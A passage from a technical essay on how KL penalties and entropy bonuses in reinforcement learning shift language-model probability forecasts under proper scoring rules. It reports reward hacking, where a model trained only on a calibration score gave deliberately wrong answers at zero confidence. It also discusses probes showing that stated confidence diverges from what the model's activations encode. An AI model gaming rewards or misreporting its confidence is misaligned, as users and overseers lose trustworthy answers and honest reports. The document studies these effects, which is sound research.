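| Underconfidence-4 | 0.73 | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.56 | 5 | 0.01 |

All five scoring rules are strictly proper and give a reward of exactly 1 for a correct answer stated with certainty. But at a belief of 0.9, the same β affects the forecast 35 times as strongly under one rule as under another.

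In experiments with three small models, Tan and colleagues found that the rewards near the top of this list tended to produce more overconfident models. They attribute this to an asymmetry in those rewards, which penalise overconfidence less than an equal amount of underconfidence. The table suggests that weak correction also contributes. Language models often start out overconfident, and a reward that is nearly flat at high confidence does little to correct this, whether a KL penalty opposes the correction or training simply ends. If a model started out underconfident, the asymmetry would still favour overconfidence, whereas weak correction would leave the model underconfident.

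Their other experiments show that a model can have a good ECE and still be useless. When the only reward was a Brier or log score on the stated confidence, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B fell to nearly zero on every dataset. As the theory for self-chosen answers predicted, a model can earn the maximum score by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. A model that always does this is perfectly calibrated.

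A correctness bonus prevents deliberate wrong answers only if it is large enough relative to the score. With a Brier score of weight 2, a deliberate wrong answer gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below 50 percent. Tan and colleagues tested this combined reward on a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed some of the source texts. Compared with a pure correctness reward, accuracy fell from 63 to 53 percent on easy questions and from 21 to 10 percent on hard ones. A model that only forecasts on questions set by someone else cannot raise its reward this way.

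Training with a proper score can also leave large calibration errors. In *GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model assigns probabilities to eight ranges of how much faster one GPU program will run than another. Its ECE was 0.441 before training. Training with a reward for the correct range lowered it by 0.031, and training with a Brier score added lowered it by 0.106, to about 0.335. Adding a score that accounts for the order of the ranges lowered it by only 0.025. The remaining errors are far larger than the shifts the formulas give for coefficients such as 0.001 or 0.005 and a moderate reference spread.

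*Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a KL penalty, but it doesn't show how the penalty affects forecasts trained on a proper score, because it never combines the two. One run used GRPO with a k3 penalty toward a frozen model of the atmosphere. Its reward was the critical success index, which measures how many extreme events the forecast caught relative to misses and false alarms. This index scores yes/no warnings and doesn't reward truthful probabilities. A separate run optimised a proper score for ensembles directly, with no KL term in the loss.

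### How to measure the shift directly

None of the comparisons above changes β or α while holding everything else fixed. An experiment that did could reuse Bereket and Leskovec's synthetic design with a real language model. Each question would belong to an invented category with a fixed chance of a "yes", which the model could learn only from outcomes. After enough training, the model's belief should be close to the known chance, so the experimenter could compare reports with beliefs directly.

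Before training, the experimenter would ask the reference model each question about 50 times to measure the average m and spread s of its reports. One set of training runs would use β = 0, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.04 with a frozen reference model, and a second set would vary α with β at zero. All runs would need the same reward scale, no division by the standard deviation and a correct estimate of the divergence, such as k1 in the reward. They should continue until the reports stop changing, because a run that ends early looks like one with a larger β.

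The main result would be the signed gap between the mean report and the belief on each question, plotted against m − p. If the theory is right, the points should lie near a line whose slope is the pull weight, which is β/(β + 2s²) for the Brier reward. Using two reference models, one that hedges and one that is overconfident, would make the test stronger. A KL penalty should pull the reports in opposite directions for the two models, while an entropy bonus should have much the same effect for both.

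Using real events would make the experiment more convincing but would require far more questions. A single outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.45 around its probability. Detecting an average shift of 2 percentage points at two standard errors therefore takes about 2,000 questions on which the shift has the same direction, and detecting a shift of 1 point takes about 8,000.

Measuring the belief is also harder with real events. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's internal confidence from how consistently it gives the same answer. This works for the paper's goal of making stated confidence match that consistency. It would not recover the belief behind a forecast, as defined here, because a model can answer "yes" every time it is asked when the evidence supports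 only a 70 percent probability. The unpenalised training run would be a better guide to the belief, if it has converged.

### Other causes of hedging

Many forecasting systems involve no reinforcement learning on forecasts, so if one rarely forecasts above 90 percent, a penalty in such training is not the reason. One example is BLF, which Ye and colleagues tested as a baseline. It leaves the language model unchanged and has it keep a running record of its probabilities while it searches for evidence. The model's general training may have included KL penalties, but the reward there was not a proper score on forecasts, so the shift derived for forecasting rewards does not apply.

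BLF moderates its forecasts in two other ways. It keeps forecasts on yes/no questions between 5 and 95 percent, so a belief of 99 percent becomes a forecast of 95 percent. It also averages the forecasts from four runs.

Averaging causes hedging when the runs have different information. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 50 percent, and two runs each find an independent piece of evidence that favours it by 4 to 1. Each run correctly forecasts 80 percent, so the average is also 80 percent. Combining both pieces of evidence gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94 percent, so the average is 14 points too low. If the runs have the same evidence and differ only through random scatter, averaging removes the scatter and causes no hedging.

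If a model hasn't found the decisive news, a forecast of 70 percent may be exactly right for what it knows, even if the market is at 95 percent. The forecast matches the model's belief, so it isn't hedging by the definition used here. Khan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a model they had not yet trained to forecast. It overestimated the speed of slow programs and underestimated the speed of the fastest ones, as one would expect if it couldn't tell them apart well.

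Developers train assistants to avoid overstatement, which may also make their stated probabilities too cautious. A KL penalty toward such an assistant would pass on part of that caution, in proportion to the pull weight. But some starting models in the published runs were overconfident instead. Before reinforcement learning, GLM-4.5-Air had a Brier loss of 0.801 on Forecast-Dojo when given no news articles. A forecaster that gave every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. The confidence intervals overlap, but the result suggests that the model was too confident when it knew little. A penalty toward that model would probably have made uninformed forecasts too extreme.

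The likely size of the shift is also evidence against the KL penalty as the main cause. In the earlier example with a spread of 0.10, a fixed reference model shifted the mean report by 1 point at β = 0.001 and by 4 points at β = 0.005, while averaging runs with different evidence shifted it by 14 points. The penalty becomes a plausible main cause if the reference model gives nearly the same number on every run, or if β is around 0.04 or higher and the reference model stays fixed.

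A developer with access to the models can check these causes one at a time. If the reference model already hedges, the hedging did not start with the forecasting run. If single runs are calibrated but their average is too moderate, the averaging is the cause. If the model's forecasts become more extreme and stay calibrated when it is given more evidence, it lacked information. The sign of the KL penalty is that reports are too low on questions where the reference model's average is below the trained model's belief, and too high where it is above.

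## Whether the shift makes forecasts worse

The KL penalty and the entropy bonus are forms of *regularisation*, extra terms that restrain what training can do to a model. In most of machine learning, developers add such terms because they improve predictions. The argument that they corrupt forecasts needs five premises:

1. The model has a belief that can differ from its report.
2. Without the penalties, training would lead the model to report that belief.
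3. The penalties move the best report away from the belief.
4. Training gets close to the best report.
5. The move makes forecasts less accurate or less honest.

The formulas derived so far establish the third premise. Whether most of the others hold depends on what "belief" means. If it means the forecast that makes the best possible use of the model's information, moving away from it must make forecasts less accurate on average, but unpenalised training may never reach it. If it means whatever forecast unpenalised training produces, unpenalised training reaches it by definition, but it may contain errors that a penalty would correct. The argument has to use the same meaning throughout.

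### What the belief could be

The belief, as defined so far, is a fact about the model's information, and the network does not have to store it as a number.

Ye and colleagues use a related but broader target, the best forecast anyone could make from the articles the model retrieved. They prove that a forecaster's total shortfall in expected score is the sum of two gaps. The information gap is the score lost because the model missed articles it could have found, and the reporting gap is the score lost because its reported forecast differs from the target. The reporting gap includes any loss from misunderstanding the articles, so much of it may be unrelated to penalties.

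To measure the effect of training on each gap, they saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air retrieved before and after training, and had several models forecast from them without further searching. On the same articles, the trained model's Brier loss was about 0.06 lower than the untrained model's. Switching to the articles that the trained model found lowered the loss by only 0.011 to 0.016. Training therefore mainly improved how the model used its evidence. With no articles, the trained model's loss was still 0.035 lower, which suggests that part of the gain came from a change in its default forecasts.

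In a stronger version of the first premise, the belief is something that can be measured inside the network. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained with reinforcement learning to forecast, which answers open questions about the news and states its confidence in each answer. They trained probes, small classifiers that take the network's internal activations as input, to predict whether an answer would turn out right. The best-calibrated probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidences. Answers with a stated confidence of about 93 percent were right 70 percent of the time, and those at about 75 percent were right 44 percent.

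The probe's calibration doesn't show that the network contained the right probability while the model's stated confidence differed from it. The probe was trained on outcomes, and it was no better than the stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, each method gave the right one the higher value about 76 percent of the time. A simple curve that turned 93 into 70 and 75 into 44 could have achieved much the same calibration without revealing a hidden belief.

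The result for GLM-4.5-Air is stronger evidence. The probe ranked 78 percent of such pairs correctly, compared with 69 percent for the stated confidence. The advantage persisted when Sarfati and colleagues excluded runs whose reasoning had already mentioned a probability. Rescaling the stated confidences cannot change their order, so the activations must have contained information missing from the stated confidences. For a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's advantage was not statistically clear after a similar exclusion.

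The probability a model reports can be less accurate than the best forecast its information supports. It is less clear whether the network computes that better forecast itself, because a probe may be assembling it from separate pieces of evidence. Stronger evidence would come from a probe trained without forecasting outcomes, for example on dice and card questions with known odds. Suppose this probe gave 0.9 on a question where the model reported 0.7, and the model placed bets that make sense only at 0.9. If editing the activations also changed the bets, it would be reasonable to call 0.9 the model's belief.

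Sarfati and colleagues did part of this by removing articles from the prompt one at a time, or inserting a misleading one, and comparing the change in stated confidence with the change in a probe's output. The two moved in the same direction in 84 percent of cases. The written reasoning was a less reliable guide to the model's belief: in 23 percent of the cases where removing an article changed the stated confidence by more than five points, the reasoning did not change beyond its usual variation between runs.

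When a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family had to answer without reasoning first, its stated confidence barely changed, and two thirds of its answers matched the ones it usually gave after reasoning. This gives some support to the simplifying assumption that the belief doesn't depend on the reasoning text.

An experimenter could isolate a penalty's effect by training the same model with and without it and fitting a probe to each version. If the penalty only shifts reports, the two probes should forecast equally well, and the penalised model's reports should differ more from its probe's output than the other model's do. If the penalty also prevents the model from learning to use evidence, the penalised model's probe should forecast worse.

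### Whether training would reach the belief

Under a proper scoring rule, reporting one's true belief earns the highest expected reward, but each training event has only one outcome. In the earlier example, where a KL penalty moved a report from 0.90 to 0.86, the expected Brier reward is 0.0016 higher for 0.90. On a single event, the difference between the two rewards has a standard deviation of 0.024, fifteen times as large. The expected difference reaches two standard errors only after about 900 outcomes. With 100 outcomes, the observed frequency of a 90 percent event has a standard deviation of three points, so chance alone could move the forecast almost as far as the penalty's four points.

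Bereket and Leskovec's synthetic experiment shows that training can get close to the belief under good conditions, where each probability has about 500 questions and each category has its own parameters. Few news questions share a known probability, so the model has to work out which past questions are similar. They also share parameters, so a change to one forecast changes others.

Another experiment by Ye and colleagues shows how far apart two unpenalised runs can end up. Their main run forecast each of 1,028 events at several dates, which gave 3,965 forecasts to score. A comparison run used the same events and the same number of updates, but only one date per event. Its Brier loss on new questions was 0.668, compared with 0.626 for the main run. The difference was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event was settled and 0.017 for those made in the last three days.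 Some of it may come from better searching, but the single-date run had clearly not learned everything those outcomes could teach. (Forecasts of the same event share one outcome, so the main run had four times as many rewards but no more independent outcomes.)

Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding a single noisy outcome can encourage reasoning that rationalises whatever happened, and that some training setups favour forecasts close to the base rate. Such forecasts would look like the result of a strong penalty even if β and α were zero.

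One model, the football model of Singh and colleagues, probably made nearly the best possible use of its inputs. It had the same Brier score as a frontier model without special training and a simple table of past results. Since three such different methods tied, there is probably little left to extract from the inputs they share. Singh and colleagues attribute the betting market's small remaining advantage to live information that none of the three had. But their training reward was an average over past games, which avoids most of the noise of single outcomes.

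Korbak and colleagues distinguish between training toward the wrong distribution and approximating the right one badly. The formulas for the shift describe only the target distribution. Approximating the target badly can add to the shift, as early stopping usually does, or mask it. Imperfect training therefore weakens the fourth premise, but it doesn't mean the penalty is harmless.

### Which misreports are cheap

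How far a penalty or chance moves the reports also depends on how much expected reward is lost by reporting c when the belief is p. Tan and colleagues call this loss the *miscalibration penalty*. Unlike the KL penalty, it is part of the scoring rule. For the Brier reward it is (c − p)², which is the same in both directions, but other strictly proper rules penalize errors more in one direction than the other. The table shows the miscalibration penalty at a belief of 0.7.

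| Reward | Report of 0.9 | Report of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Brier plus correctness | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |
| Log | 0.154 | 0.082 |

If a scoring rule penalizes errors less in one direction, the same KL penalty moves the report further in that direction. One example uses the Brier-log hybrid with β = 0.04, a reference spread of 0.10 and a belief of 0.70. A reference average of 0.90 raises the most likely report to 0.79, and a reference average of 0.50 lowers it to 0.57. Under the Brier reward, the reports would be 0.83 and 0.57, each 13 points from the belief.

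Tan and colleagues suggest that a model unsure of its chance of being right has an incentive to err in the direction that loses less reward. Uncertainty alone doesn't create this incentive. If the chance is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8, the expected reward for any report is the same as if the chance were 0.7, so a report of 0.7 is best under every strictly proper rule. The asymmetry matters when the model's reports vary randomly around a centre. If the chance is 0.7 and each report is equally likely to be 0.1 above or below the centre, the best centre is 0.67 under the hybrid reward and 0.70 under the Brier reward.

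This may help explain why the calibration of trained models in their experiments mostly followed the order of the table. The exception was Qwen 3 (4B) on one mathematics dataset, where many answers had an invalid format.

These rules were meant for a model's confidence in its own answer, where a higher number always means more confidence. In a forecast of the probability of "yes", a higher number can mean less confidence, since a move from 30 to 50 percent is hedging. At a belief of 0.3, Overconfidence-4 has a miscalibration penalty of 0.029 for a report of 0.5 and 0.048 for a report of 0.1. It penalises errors toward "yes" less than equal errors toward "no", whether the belief is above or below 50 percent. The log reward treats "yes" and "no" alike, but it always penalises a move toward 50 percent less than an equal move away from it.

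### The case for shrinkage

Even if training reaches the shifted report, that report may be a better forecast than the unshifted one. Korbak and colleagues interpret the reference model as a Bayesian prior, exp(reward/β) as the evidence, and the best policy as the posterior. A posterior is supposed to differ from what the latest data alone suggest. If this interpretation is right, a forecaster who ignores the reference model is making a mistake.

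An example shows how much a prior can help. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 70 percent of the time, the reference model's report m is off by 10 points, and training has seen ten outcomes. A model that fitted these outcomes exactly would report their frequency f. The variance of f is 0.7 × 0.3/10 = 0.021, so its typical error is 14.5 points. A report that moves a share w of the way from f to m has an average squared error of

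(1 − w)² × 0.021 + w² × 0.01.

The expected squared error is smallest at w = 0.021/(0.021 + 0.01), or about 0.68. The best report therefore puts about two thirds of the weight on the reference model and has a typical error of 8.2 points, less than that of either source alone.

| Outcomes | Best weight on the reference model | Typical error of f alone | Typical error of the best mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
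| 10 | 0.68 | 14.5 points | 8.2 points |
| 100 | 0.17 | 4.6 points | 4.2 points |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 1.45 points | 1.43 points |

With a thousand outcomes, the reference model has almost nothing to add.

How this affects the argument depends on what "belief" means. If a model's belief is the forecast that makes the best use of its information, it already includes what the reference model contributes, because training started from that model. The mixture is then the belief, and the example shows that training without a penalty can miss it when there are few outcomes. A penalty can move such a model toward its belief, but if a model already combines both sources well, the same penalty would count the reference model twice.

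If the belief is whatever unpenalised training produces, a forecast can be more accurate but less honest. Suppose that nine of the ten events happened and the reference model's forecast is 0.60. Unpenalised training gives 0.90, and the best mixture gives 0.70, which happens to be the true probability. If the penalised network still computes 0.90 internally, its forecast of 0.70 is more accurate than its belief but less honest than a forecast of 0.90. If the penalty also lowered the internal estimate to 0.70, the forecast is both accurate and honest. Distinguishing these cases would require measurements inside the network.

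The example also exaggerates the benefit of a penalty because it assumes that unpenalised training fits ten outcomes exactly. A short run without a penalty stays near the reference model, so it gets some of the same shrinkage.

### Why a fixed penalty is a poor prior

The weight of a prior should fall as evidence accumulates. The log reward makes it easy to see that a fixed KL penalty does not behave this way. If k events have happened with frequency f, the probability of that record under a forecast q is

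q^(kf) × (1 − q)^(k(1 − f)).

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the k observed outcomes. If the model fits the observed frequency, the log-reward formula multiplies the reference distribution by the same expression, with 1/β in place of k. The evidence therefore counts as 1,000 outcomes when β = 0.001, 200 when β = 0.005 and 25 when β = 0.04, whatever the actual number.

The reference distribution from the earlier log-reward example, with a mean of 0.70 and a spread of 0.10, carries as much weight as 20 observations. After k outcomes, its correct weight is 20/(20 + k), which falls as k grows, but the penalty's weight stays fixed.

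| Outcomes seen | Weight under Bayes' rule | Weight at β = 0.005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

With ten outcomes, this penalty is too weak to give the protection that would justify it. With 10,000 outcomes, it still lowers a 90 percent forecast by almost two percentage points. To imitate Bayes' rule, a developer would have to set β to 1/k and lower it as outcomes came in. The right value would also differ between events with thousands of past cases, such as quarterly earnings, and events with few, such as the collapse of a governing coalition. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view so far gives little guidance on choosing such settings.

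The width of the prior is also wrong. A prior should be narrow if the reference model is usually right, but the formulas use the reference spread s, which measures only how consistent the model's reports are. In the shrinkage example with ten outcomes, the ideal weight on the reference model is 0.68. Under the Brier reward, β = 0.042 gives that weight if s is 0.10, the same size as the reference model's error. If the error is still 10 points but s is only 0.02, the same β gives a weight of 0.98, and the benefit of shrinkage almost disappears.

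The reference model's reports may not express a prior about events. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes thinking of a pre-trained language model as a predictor of what a "camera" will show, where the camera is the process that collects text from the internet. Such a model might give "70 percent" a high probability because commentators tend to write it, even if the model's internal picture of the world supports 90 percent. The paper distinguishes this internal picture, the model's latent knowledge, from the model's predictions of what the camera will show.

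Hubinger and colleagues also describe reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as one way to condition such a predictor. If we generate texts from the reference model and keep each with probability exp(R/β), where R is its expected reward, the texts we keep follow the best policy's distribution exactly. This is a valid probability because the Brier and log rewards are never positive. The policy therefore writes what the reference model would write, given that the forecast tends to score well. If commentators hedge, some of their hedging remains in the policy's texts. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure how well this description fits models that have already been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, as many reference models have.

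Finally, a Bayesian forecaster would report the posterior mean every time, while the policy samples a new report from the posterior on each run. With ten outcomes, a frequency of 0.90, the same reference distribution and the matching β of 0.1, the posterior mean is 0.77, but individual reports have a standard deviation of almost 8 percentage points.

### Using a penalty to offset overconfidence

Some training methods make forecasts too extreme. GRPO, for example, does this by dividing by the group's standard deviation. A pull toward 50 percent could in principle cancel this effect. Suppose that training doubles the log-odds of every forecast and that a penalty then moves each forecast a fixed share of the way back to 50 percent. A share of 0.32 exactly corrects the forecast for an event with an 80 percent chance.

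| True chance | Overconfident report | Share needed to correct it | Report after a pull of 0.32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.83 |

The same pull leaves forecasts for the 60 percent events overconfident and makes forecasts for the 90 percent events underconfident. An entropy bonus under the log reward would need an α of about 0.24 to produce this pull, more than 200 times the coefficient Turtel and colleagues used. At that α, single reports around 80 percent would have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

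Overconfidence in real models can be even less regular. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was nearly calibrated at confidences below 50 percent, but its 75 percent forecasts should have been 44 percent, and its 93 percent forecasts should have been 70 percent. No pull toward 50 percent can turn 75 into 44. A pull toward a lower number could, but one strong enough to do so would also take 93 far below 70.

A KL penalty pulls forecasts toward 50 percent only where the reference model's forecasts are closer to 50 percent than the trained model's. It also passes on part of the reference model's error. That error can be large for GLM-4.5-Air, which has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.255 on the news questions of Sarfati and colleagues.

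The overconfidence may also change during training. When Ye and colleagues divided by the standard deviation, the damage to the scores grew as training went on, so a coefficient that cancelled the error halfway through a run would be too small by the end. Removing the division eliminates the cause of the error, so the correction doesn't depend on when training stops.
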